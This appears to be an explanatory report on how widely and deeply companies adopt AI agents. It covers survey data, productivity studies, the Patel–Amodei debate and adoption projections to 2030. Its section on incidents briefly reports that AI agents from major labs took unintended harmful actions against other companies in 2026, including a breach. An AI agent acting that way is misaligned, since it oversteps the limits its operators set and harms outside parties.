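The obstacle that holds back the most companies is probably that the owner sees no use for AI. In North Carolina, 56.4% of businesses had no plans to use it. If 63% of those called it not applicable, that is over a third of all businesses in the state. Britain looks similar, with 80% of businesses neither using AI nor planning to, according to Technopolis Group, which helped carry out a 2025 survey of 3,500 businesses for the British government.

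Some of these owners are surely right. A roofer with two employees may have little work for an AI agent. Others may not have seen a relevant example. That would fit the INSEAD experiment, where startups found more uses for AI after studying how other companies had used it.

Most European firms that had considered AI said they lacked the expertise, while only 18% said it wasn't useful. A study of the euro area ranked the obstacles in much the same order. According to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), firms that used AI little or not at all most often named a lack of skills, followed by concerns about data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. Smaller firms were more likely to consider AI irrelevant.

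European figures can also look contradictory when they are percentages of different groups of companies. Euronews (2026) reports that only 10.32% of companies with more than 250 employees cite a lack of expertise, far below 70%. The lower figure is probably a percentage of all large companies, including those that already use AI and those that have never considered it.

Cost is a much more common obstacle in Anthropic's survey (43%) than in North Carolina (7%). One likely explanation is that a subscription looks cheap to a business that hasn't started using AI, while a company already connecting an agent to many old systems knows how expensive that work is.

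Anthropic sells agents, and the respondents to its survey were technical staff, who may notice technical obstacles more than a sales manager would. Their companies were also well ahead of most. Of these, 57% used agents for work with several stages, and 80% said their agents were already producing measurable returns. The obstacles they reported slow them down but don't necessarily stop them. Small and mid-sized businesses had more trouble with people, with 51% naming problems such as employee resistance and training.

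The percentages don't show how much delay each obstacle causes. For example, integration might delay 46% of companies by two weeks each, while change management might delay 39% by two years each.

### Why software came first

Agents spread first in programming partly because, as OpenAI explains, a codebase gives an agent clear context and tests make its output easier to verify. An agent that repairs a program can run it to see whether the repair works. The pump manufacturer has no such test for a sales proposal. A customer may take weeks to reply, and may then reject an excellent proposal because of the price.

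In *Where Enterprises are Actually Adopting AI*, Tan (2026) adds that code follows strict rules and that models can learn from the vast amount of it online. Programming is also more solitary than most office work, so engineers can often adopt a tool without persuading several departments. Tan works for a16z, which invests in AI startups.

Some of software's lead comes from programmers themselves rather than the nature of their work. Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that programmers are socially and technically close to the people who build AI and are used to trying new tools. He thought this was the biggest cause of the rapid growth in coding. AI companies also had reason to concentrate on code, since better coding agents speed up their research.

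In the Anthropic survey, 86% of organisations used coding agents for production code, but only 16% used agents for processes that span several teams or functions. Other departments also seem to be adopting agents partly for programming. Among OpenAI's business customers, nearly 75% of messages to agents are about coding or about operating computer systems or other agents. Even in design departments, almost 60% of messages to agents are about coding.

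Customer support offers a rough check of Sinofsky's point about flow charts. Tan lists it among the leading uses of AI in large companies, although support staff aren't known as early adopters of technology. Support departments lose staff often and must train replacements quickly, so they have written procedures for common requests such as refunds. Those procedures also make the work easier to give to an AI agent. Departments can count how many cases the agent resolves, and the agent can pass difficult customers to a person.

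Tan names law as a surprisingly early adopter, even though no test can show that a contract is good. Lawyers mostly use AI to search, summarise and draft, and an experienced lawyer can judge a draft by reading it. So AI can spread without automatic tests where an expert can check each result. Tests probably matter more when agents work for hours unsupervised.

### Is slow adoption an excuse for what AI can't do?

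Patel and Amodei disagree about how much of the delay comes from companies and how much from the AI. Patel called diffusion "cope", meaning an excuse people use when a model can't do a job.

Patel compares adopting AI with hiring people. Companies hire all the time, though they can't be sure whom they're getting and a new employee needs months to learn the job. An AI model can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and once one copy has proved itself, the company can use as many as it likes. If AI could do the same work, Patel argues, it should be easier to bring in than a person. Yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages.

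He has himself tried using AI to choose the best clips from interview transcripts, a task that involves only reading and writing text. He rates the results at about seven out of ten and can't coach the model to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people. A podcaster doesn't need a compliance department's approval to use a tool, so corporate procedure is a poor explanation for his choice.

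Amodei's counterexample is Claude Code. Large companies start using it later than startups, although it is easy to install and he sees no reason for their developers to start later. Besides approving the tool, large companies may have to adjust security permissions and rewrite an old program that checks code before release. Amodei said Claude could do the rewriting, but someone has to tell it to.

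Patel accepts that such procedures cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei accepts that current AI falls well short of what he expects it to become. They disagree mainly about how large each effect is.

The comparison with hiring also omits the initial setup work. Companies already have contracts, managers and payroll systems for people, while a first agent may need new rules for almost everything. The hundredth agent should need far fewer. Patel's argument therefore gets stronger over time, because a company that has used agents for years can no longer blame setup work.

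Patel also suggested that coding may be a special case, because a codebase works as a memory outside the model, which most jobs lack. Amodei replied that this shows a model can do without months of learning on the job if it can read what it needs. Both could be right about the pump manufacturer. Its agent might improve if the company wrote down who gets free delivery, or if the model could learn this by working there for six months.

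If Patel is right, AI use should jump soon after a better model comes out, even at companies that changed nothing else. Freelancers and tiny firms, which need no one's permission, should also keep hiring people for the tasks that large companies haven't handed over to AI. If Amodei is right, companies with the same model should reach the same level of use at very different times, and those that require more approvals should take longer. Use should also rise quickly after approval, even without a better model.

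A useful test would record when a company approved and connected an agent, then track how employees used it. If they used it for code but still wrote proposals without it, approvals couldn't explain the difference.

The evidence is mixed. The gap between OpenAI's leading and typical customers suggests that much depends on the company, although it doesn't show that approvals are the reason. But older and newer ChatGPT Enterprise customers sped up at the same time in early 2026, which fits Patel's view better. Anthropic also found in a survey that 91% of large enterprises used coding agents for production code, compared with 83% of smaller businesses. Approvals evidently don't keep large companies from adopting a tool that works well, though the survey doesn't show how long approvals took.

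Amodei is therefore probably right about much of the remaining delay in programming, where the tools plainly work. Patel's explanation is more convincing for jobs that depend on taste or unwritten knowledge, where many companies would probably still need people even if every department approved an agent. Neither explains the differences between the startups in the INSEAD experiment, which all had the same tools and few people to ask for approval.

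## Does a lead in AI use bring more output or profit?

In software, where companies use AI most heavily, developers who adopt it write far more code but release only about 30% more software. Most executives say AI hasn't yet changed their firm's productivity. Companies that use AI widely tend to perform better and grow faster, but many were ahead before they adopted it. So companies that use little AI have probably missed out on less so far than the gap in use suggests.

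### Much more code, a little more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combined public records of each developer's work with Microsoft's internal data on which AI tools each developer used between 2022 and 2026. The tools belong to three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that finish an assigned task alone.

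The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been about equally active in the same week one year earlier. Developers who seem not to use AI today would have made a poor comparison, because many use it privately. The two groups' work followed similar trends before adoption, which supports the comparison. But it would still overstate the agent's usefulness if developers adopted one just as they began a big project.

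The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version packaged for users.

| Measure of a developer's output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The count of releases may understate the gain, since a team that publishes a new version every two weeks can put more into each one without publishing more often. To see whether people used the extra software, Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four. But new apps as a group did not attract more use in their first three months in any of the marketplaces, judging by downloads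 or ratings. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, such as an ordering tool built by a pump manufacturer's engineers, because it doesn't appear in an app store.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that GitHub holds nearly two million public files with instructions for coding agents, but that rising public activity doesn't establish how much more usable software people have produced.

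### Why speeding up one step isn't enough

Suppose a team spends ten hours on each new feature: four writing the code, three reviewing it, and three testing and releasing it. If AI makes the writing four times as fast, cutting it to one hour, each feature takes seven hours and the team can finish 43% more features in the same time. Even if the writing took no time at all, the team could finish only 67% more.

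That assumes the programmers can spend the hours they save on reviewing and testing. If separate reviewers do that work and have no spare time, the extra code waits for review and the team releases no more than before.

Demirer and colleagues estimate how strongly later human work limits the gain. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and high when either will do. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights,

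output = ((C^(−3) + H^(−3)) / 2)^(−1/3),

where C is the amount of code, H is the human effort that follows, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further unless people also do more of the later work, or do it faster.

This is a good reason not to treat a gap in token use as an equally large gap in results. A firm that uses eight times as much AI as its rival could sell only a few percent more.

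### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limits on their use of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

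The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared developers who started using it at different times. If one developer began in July and a colleague still hadn't by August, the change in the colleague's pull requests over those months shows roughly how the first developer's would have changed without AI.

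On this comparison, AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. Only 12% came as soon as people started using it, and the rest came as they used it more. The true effect could be as high as a factor of 2.09 if AI also caused the increase shared by all developers, for example through automated reviews. It could also be lower. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% to 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero by the usual standard.

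The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't meeting the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. But He and colleagues couldn't measure how much any of this was worth to customers.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The proportion of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, so quality hasn't visibly collapsed, but this measure can miss problems that take years to appear.

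The age of the code may matter most for mainstream companies. AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate stores of code) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. Still, a bank with 30-year-old systems would probably gain less than this company did. He and colleagues call their result an upper bound.

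### When extra output pays for the AI

The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month in pay and overheads, spending $856 on AI covers its cost if it adds about 6% to the value of that engineer's work. That looks easy to achieve even if most of the extra code is worth little. This estimate leaves out other AI tools and the added work of reviewing.

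The heaviest users need much larger gains to break even. Ramp's top 1% of firms spent $10,200 per employee on AI in October, though some of that bought AI for the firms' products, which customers pay for directly. To cover the full amount, an employee who costs $15,000 a month would have to produce 68% more. A firm can therefore lead in AI use and still earn less from it than a more careful rival.

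Extra output also doesn't automatically become profit. If one design agency halves its costs with AI, it can keep the savings as profit or undercut its competitors. Once its competitors have halved their costs too, customers will probably get most of the benefit through lower prices, so some of the value of a lead depends on how long it lasts.

### What executives see in their own firms

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. That figure includes firms that don't use AI. If only firms using AI reported an effect, about one in six of the firms using it had seen one.

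The average gain across all the firms was 0.29%. The researchers calculated this by counting an effect of under 5% as 2.5% and anything larger as 7.5%, so a firm that had doubled its productivity would count as a gain of only 7.5%. If one firm in a hundred had done so, the true average would be about 1.2%, roughly four times the published figure. The survey is a good guide to the ordinary firm, but its average would barely reflect very large gains at a few firms.

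The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expect about 2.25%. They have a good record of predicting their own sales and employment a year ahead, but they have much less experience with AI. They also answered in the winter of 2025–26, before most office workers had tried an agent.

If the average forecast is right, a company that missed the whole gain would be only 1.4% behind. But forecasts varied widely, with 60% of executives expecting no effect and 12% expecting AI to raise productivity by more than 5%.

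The Census Bureau's data look more favourable to heavy users. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more business functions and for more tasks performed better commercially, as did those that invested more in adapting their operations. Firms with AI in many functions were also more likely to have cut jobs because of it, although only 2% of all firms had done so. The link with performance held up in the paper's statistical checks, but it is a correlation.

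### Why better firms may simply adopt earlier

A researcher who can't see how well firms are managed might credit AI with growth that comes from good management. In a hypothetical group of ten firms, five are well managed and grow by 10% a year, and five are badly managed and grow by 2%. Four of the well-managed firms and one of the badly managed firms adopt AI, which has no effect on any of them. The adopters still grow by 8.4% a year on average, against 3.6% for the rest.

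Yotzov and colleagues found the same pattern in real firms, where more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. It also appears among individuals. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the first developers to adopt AI had already been much more productive than their coworkers.

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) tried to deal with this problem in their study of hiring, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*. They linked payments through Ramp to staff records for 21,559 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They then grouped adopters by spending per employee in those first three months, and compared each group with firms that would later adopt at a similar level of spending.

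Over the two years after adoption, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee had 10.2% more staff than the comparison suggested they would have had without adopting AI. Their entry-level staff grew by 12%. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change.

Comparing early adopters with later ones is much better than comparing them with firms that never adopt, but it can't remove every difference. A startup might close a funding round, buy AI tools and hire ten people in the same few months. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* notes that many of the firms are startups or have venture backing, so investors expect them to grow with or without AI. The gains were also concentrated in the information sector.

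The small amounts spent on AI make it harder to believe that AI caused all the growth. The heavy spenders paid an average of $33.67 per employee a month in that early period, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. For a firm with 100 employees, that is about $40,000 a year, while ten more employees could easily cost $1 million a year. AI might have brought in enough business to pay for them, especially if the firm's AI spending rose later, but it seems at least as likely that the firm was growing for other reasons.

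Headcount is also a poor measure of success, because a company can profit from AI by expanding or by doing the same work with fewer people. In a worldwide survey by S&P Global, the share of businesses reporting that AI had reduced their headcount was five percentage points larger than the share reporting an increase. Ramp's customers include many young companies, which may be one reason its result differs from S&P Global's.

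The INSEAD experiment randomly chose which firms got help with AI, which avoids the problem of better firms adopting it first. The firms that got help had higher revenue, but the experiment covered only tiny startups over a few months.

### Why productivity might fall before it rises

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a valuable technology can look useless or even harmful at first because firms have to invest in new procedures, training and better records before they benefit from it. Ordinary statistics count little of this as investment, so measured productivity dips and later rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

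Suppose 100 employees make 100 pumps a month. For a year, ten of them stop making pumps and prepare the company's records and routines for AI. The company now makes 90 pumps a month with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The preparation is valuable, but it doesn't count as output. After the ten return to production, the 100 employees make 115 pumps a month. Measured productivity is then 15% above its starting level, but this overstates AI's own contribution because part of the gain is a return on the year of preparation.

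In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in American manufacturing, using surveys they designed with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. They studied AI that predates ChatGPT, such as cameras that inspect products for defects. They combined each plant's answers about AI use into an index and looked at the effect of a difference of one standard deviation, which is fairly large but common between plants.

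Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the index were 1.33% less productive than plants with similar equipment, management, worker education and other digital technology. The true short-run effect could be worse, because better plants would normally be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide a loss.

The researchers therefore also used a less direct method. Some plant managers said a lack of AI expertise was holding back adoption, and plants whose managers didn't say this used more AI. If such expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI, comparing the two groups shows AI's effect, which was a 44% loss in productivity. McElheran and colleagues don't think this is typical, since it applies only to plants whose adoption depended on having the expertise. The assumption that expertise matters only through AI use is also hard to verify, because a plant with AI experts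 may differ in other ways that affect its productivity. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* called its evidence causal, while the newer one treats the 44% as one piece of evidence among several.

The losses came only partly from what statistics leave out. Plants that used AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and roughly half of their productivity loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well, such as tracking production targets. A mainstream company could make the same mistake if it replaces its routines too eagerly.

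Among firms that survived the next four years, those that had used AI early grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while the whole sector shrank by 1.5%. These results probably look better than they were because they leave out the firms that closed.

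McElheran and colleagues couldn't see exactly when each business adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts. This limits the J-curve's use in judging today's leaders. If a company has spent heavily on AI for two years without becoming more productive, its productivity figures can't show whether the gains are still to come or the money was wasted. The dip may also be shallower than it was in factories, because today's office agents need no new machinery.

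### Do 95% of company AI pilots fail?

The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Fortune (2025) helped make it widely known that August. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

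The 95% comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI.

| Share of organisations that had | Tools built for a particular task | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 60% | 80% |
| Run a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Implemented them successfully | 5% | 40% |

Only 5% of organisations had succeeded with a task-specific tool, but 80% had never piloted one. Among the 20% that had, the failure rate was 75%. The podcaster Robert Wiblin makes this point in a rebuttal of the claim. Four in five organisations that piloted a general chatbot went on to implement it.

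The one-in-four success rate is also unreliable. If the chart describes the 52 organisations in the interviews, 20% is about ten of them and 5% is two or three, so one more success would have changed the rate considerably. Challapally and colleagues say their figures are "directionally accurate" and are based on individual interviews rather than companies' official reports.

The report also counted a tool as successful only if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day might well not qualify. The summary's claim that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return" doesn't follow from the chart. Workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, and the 5% success figure excludes any benefit from that.

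Some pilots may also have had too little time to succeed. Wiblin writes that the researchers looked for success within six months, but according to their report, large companies took nine months or longer to move from a pilot to full use. The interviews took place in the first half of 2025, when agents were new. The report also recommends technical standards for connecting agents, including NANDA's own, so its publishers had an interest in showing that existing tools didn't work.

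The chart in MIT NANDA's report shows where the 95% comes from, but a reader has to notice that its percentages are of all organisations, not of pilots. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) complained that the report never shows the figure's source. The report supports the narrower claim that few large companies had got tailored AI systems working well by mid-2025.

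Two months after the MIT figure spread, the Wharton business school reported that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, compares the two figures as an example of how people pick the number they like. The figures needn't conflict. A company that spends $100,000 on subscriptions and saves $110,000 worth of staff time has a positive return, but its executives might never notice a difference in the accounts.

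## What could shorten or widen the gap over the next few years?

In June 2026, OpenAI's typical business customers were seven to 13 months behind its heaviest users in their use of AI. If typical customers' use keeps growing at its present pace, the gap will be about two and a half years at the end of 2028. Slower growth among the heaviest users would barely change this, because they have already reached the levels that typical customers would reach by then. Faster growth among typical customers would make the gap smaller than projected, and spending data from autumn 2026 show some sign of faster growth.

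### Agents that need less setup

Easier setup mainly affects how deeply companies use agents and how long they take to catch up. It shortens the time between buying an agent and using it for routine work, but does little for a company that sees no use for AI.

OpenAI now offers several ways to avoid the setup work. An employee can share her screen with the agent, have it remember how she works, or let it operate websites as a person would. Its ChatGPT Work product gives agents to staff who don't program. The salesperson at the pump manufacturer could therefore show the agent an order instead of waiting for the IT department to connect it to the order system. She would still need permission and have to explain which customers get free delivery.

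Manufacturers may have the most to gain. Among OpenAI's business customers, they use ChatGPT more intensively than any other industry but rank low in their use of Codex and the API. Their staff evidently see a use for AI, so moving from chatbots to agents looks harder for them than getting staff to use AI at all.

However, easier setup helps only if the agent is worth setting up. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, said in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) that apart from coding agents, the AI labs hadn't yet built a product that meaningfully raises most white-collar workers' productivity.

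### AI inside software that companies already own

A company that keeps its customer records in Salesforce has already approved the supplier, loaded its data and decided who can see what. If Salesforce adds an agent, much of the slow work of adopting it is done. Adoption could therefore rise quickly, even at companies that never decide to buy AI.

a16z describes several products of this kind. Docusign's Iris reviews contracts, Atlassian's Rovo routes and resolves staff requests, and Klaviyo's Composer builds marketing campaigns. Salesforce and Anthropic have also announced Claudeforce, which lets people work with their Salesforce records from inside Claude.

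The effect on depth is likely to be smaller. a16z sorts agents by how much judgement they need: some find information, some follow fixed procedures, some apply a company's policies to unclear cases, and some decide what the company should do. A year ago, most established software suppliers offered only agents that find information. More of their agents now follow procedures, and a few apply narrow policies that people have written.

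These agents also work mainly with the records their software vendor holds. An agent in Salesforce can read the pump customer's history, but the current prices may be in SAP and the delivery date in a supplier's email. a16z argues that this leaves room for startups that handle the whole job. It invests in such startups, so it has a reason to stress the limit, but the problem is familiar to people who have had to copy data between office systems.

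### Outside engineers and new recruits

Some AI laboratories send engineers to large customers, either directly or through joint ventures, to connect AI agents to their systems and redesign a process. Such a team can help a company achieve in months what it might take years to learn alone. These teams can deepen AI use at the companies they visit, but they can visit only a small share of companies. A laboratory with 200 teams, each spending three months with a customer, would reach 800 companies a year, while the United States has tens of thousands of companies with at least 250 employees.

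People who change jobs carry knowledge too. In the INSEAD experiment, a few hours of examples from other firms led startups to find more uses for AI, so even one recruit who has worked at an AI-native firm could be valuable. But AI-native firms employ few people. The 990 AI startups in Kim and Koning's Y Combinator sample had about 13 workers each, or roughly 13,000 in total. If a tenth of those workers moved to mainstream companies each year, those companies would gain 1,300 recruits. Mainstream companies will probably have to get most of the knowledge from each other.

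### New firms in place of old ones

The average firm can also catch up without any existing firm changing, if new firms use more AI than the ones that close. In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms, 25 use AI. Each year eight firms close, including two that use AI, and eight open, including four that use it. Even if the surviving firms change nothing, adoption rises by two percentage points a year.

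Some evidence fits this pattern. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms, and Allen cites research showing that the formation of AI-related businesses jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. But turnover is too slow to explain much of the recent growth. US adoption rose by more than seven percentage points in the 11 months to October 2026, over three times as fast as in the example. Turnover is even slower when firms are weighted by number of employees, because new firms start small.

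a16z describes a startup that managed without the records established companies have long counted on to protect them from newcomers. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, trained a downloadable model on about 1,750 simulated assignments, averaging about 50 criteria each for a good result. It used public, synthetic and expert-written material, and initially no customer data. But Harvey sells to law firms, and an AI-native startup that supplies the older firms in its industry helps them catch up.

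### Faster improvement in the models

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6)), while typical customers' use of AI grows about 2.4-fold.

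Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. If the trend continued to the end of 2028, the horizon would be around 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

Companies that have already connected agents to their systems can give them longer jobs on the day a better model comes out. Companies whose staff paste questions into a chatbot gain much less, because few of those questions would take a person 27 hours. Fast progress should therefore widen the gap in depth and lengthen catch-up time at first. It could later reduce both if better models also do more of the setup. Both effects appeared to some degree in early 2026, when use grew faster among all kinds of customers but fastest among the leaders.

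Real work may not follow METR's trend. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and results that software can't score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If even the laboratories can't give AI tasks as long as the benchmarks suggest, the leaders' advantage will probably grow more slowly than the models' scores.

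### Gains that compound

The clearest case of AI use leading to more AI use is in the AI labs. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

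This widens the gap between the laboratories and everyone else, but its effect on other companies is less clear. Anthropic passes on most of its gains to leading and trailing companies alike by selling them better models. A laboratory keeps the advantage to itself only while it uses a model that customers can't buy.

Lifland and colleagues now expect that sometime in 2027 a laboratory would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. If they are right, projections of business use to 2028 that extrapolate from today's growth, including those below, could be badly wrong.

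Gains can compound in ordinary companies too. Each time an expert corrects an agent's contract review, the company can use the correction to improve the next one. a16z separates the knowledge about a profession in such corrections from the knowledge about one firm, such as its appetite for risk. The professional knowledge can improve the supplier's product for every customer, so a law firm that starts in 2028 benefits from corrections made since 2026. The knowledge about one firm stays with that firm, and only this gives an early user a lead that latecomers can't buy.

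### Token prices

Cheaper tokens would probably help the leading companies more than those behind. Another 41% fall in token prices, like the one between March and September, would save Ramp's median firm less than $7 per employee a month and its top tenth about $330. Few light users of AI are held back by another $7 per employee. The leaders might well spend the $330 on more tokens, which would widen the gap in how heavily companies use AI.

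Higher prices would have the opposite effect and hit the heaviest users first, but an increase doesn't look imminent. Kharazian told Nolan that the laboratories were deep in a price war. Businesses were also choosing cheaper models that were good enough for most of their work. The most expensive models' share of tokens on Ramp peaked at 53% in August and then fell to 45%. If leaders can do much of their work on cheap models, cost will take longer to limit their use of AI.

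### Incidents involving agents

Attacks by AI agents give cautious security departments a reason to delay adoption. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took harmful actions against other companies, which their developers hadn't intended. Nolan suggests that these attacks may slow adoption by damaging trust. A US Senate subcommittee opened an investigation into how OpenAI handled one of the attacks, a July breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

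So far there is little sign that growth in the number of firms using AI is slowing. The rate in the Census Bureau's survey rose by 1.2 points in the ten weeks before 26 July. It rose by 2.8 points in the ten weeks after, to 24.6%, according to figures from Kent Applied. Paid adoption among Ramp's customers slipped from 56.1% in August to 55.9% in September, as Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*, but it rose to 56.8% in October. A one-month pause at that level could have many causes.

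Counts of users would be slow to show the damage from an incident. A bank that reads about a rogue agent is more likely to refuse agents access to its payment system than to cancel its chatbot subscriptions. It would still count as an adopter, but its use would remain shallow. Incidents can also hold back leaders, as when OpenAI cut its own agents' access in July. A serious incident at an ordinary customer would probably do more to widen the gap, because mainstream companies have more to lose and less experience of limiting what agents can do.

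### Rules and limits on access

A government that delays the release of a strong model lengthens the laboratories' lead over their customers. If OpenAI's staff have a model in March and customers get it in June instead of April, the customers are two months further behind on anything that needs it. Leading and typical customers wait equally long, so the delay doesn't directly change the gap between them. It may narrow the gap, since the leaders would have made more use of the model.

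Access limits that differ by country could matter more. Nolan reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving Britain's AI Security Institute advance access, and that British officials feared US restrictions could limit allies' access. An insurer in London might then trail one in New York no matter how well it organised its work.

Rules can also speed up adoption by making risks easier to judge. The Trump administration's framework for AI has no process for reporting incidents publicly, so a company's lawyers must rely on news reports when they assess an agent. The European Union requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities.

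### What firms plan, and whether they do it

The BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers have predicted overall adoption well. Allen found that about 9% of firms planned to use AI at the beginning of 2025, and that adoption had reached that level by the end of June.

The Census Bureau reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. By the end of June 2026, 21.7% were, and by early October the rate had passed 23%. Firms' expectations therefore look realistic or a little low. These totals don't show whether individual firms followed their plans, since some may have given up while others started using AI without planning to.

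Firms' plans to use AI give little sign that industries are converging. In May, the share of information firms that expected to use AI was about two percentage points higher than the share already using it. In retail, the expected share was about three points higher, so the gap between the two sectors would shrink by only about a point if firms followed their plans.

As a rough projection, 43% of US firms will use AI at the end of 2028 if adoption keeps rising by about 0.7 percentage points a month, as it did from November 2025 to October 2026. A logistic curve through the figures for those two months gives 44% if adoption can never exceed 60%, and 50% if every firm could eventually adopt.

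AI adoption could plausibly level off well below 100%. In Canada, the share of businesses planning to use AI has more than doubled since 2024, yet 52.7% still have no plans to, according to *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026).

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed projections of how widely AI will spread. Its model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. It calculates the share of all work done with AI by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by how often people use AI for those tasks.

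They put the second of these figures, which they call diffusion, at 10% in mid-2026. This is a judgement based on the Census Bureau's counts of firms and workers using AI, which they lowered because adopters use it for few tasks and only some of the time. In their model, diffusion then follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The table's values for the ends of 2027 and 2028 were calculated with their formula, and the others are theirs or simple products of theirs.

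| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, end of 2027 | | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Diffusion, end of 2028 | | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Diffusion, start of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks that AI affects, start of 2030 | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of all work done with AI, start of 2030 | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

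Diffusion varies more between the scenarios than any other driver of output. It triples from the modest case to the extreme one, while the share of affected tasks rises 2.5-fold and the gain per task about 2.7-fold. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Korinek says that AI that "can do amazing things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults, most of whom have no special knowledge of how companies adopt software. The median answer was that in 2030 people will use AI for 40% of the work it can do, and the middle half of answers ranged from 22% to 61%.

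Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to spread more slowly than most people assume, Nolan reports. The economist Ben Moll, who commented on a draft of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, doubts predictions of explosive growth, partly because automation would have to spread much faster than it ever has. According to the paper, some reviewers saw its extreme case as a thought experiment, while others thought its modest case understated what is already visible.

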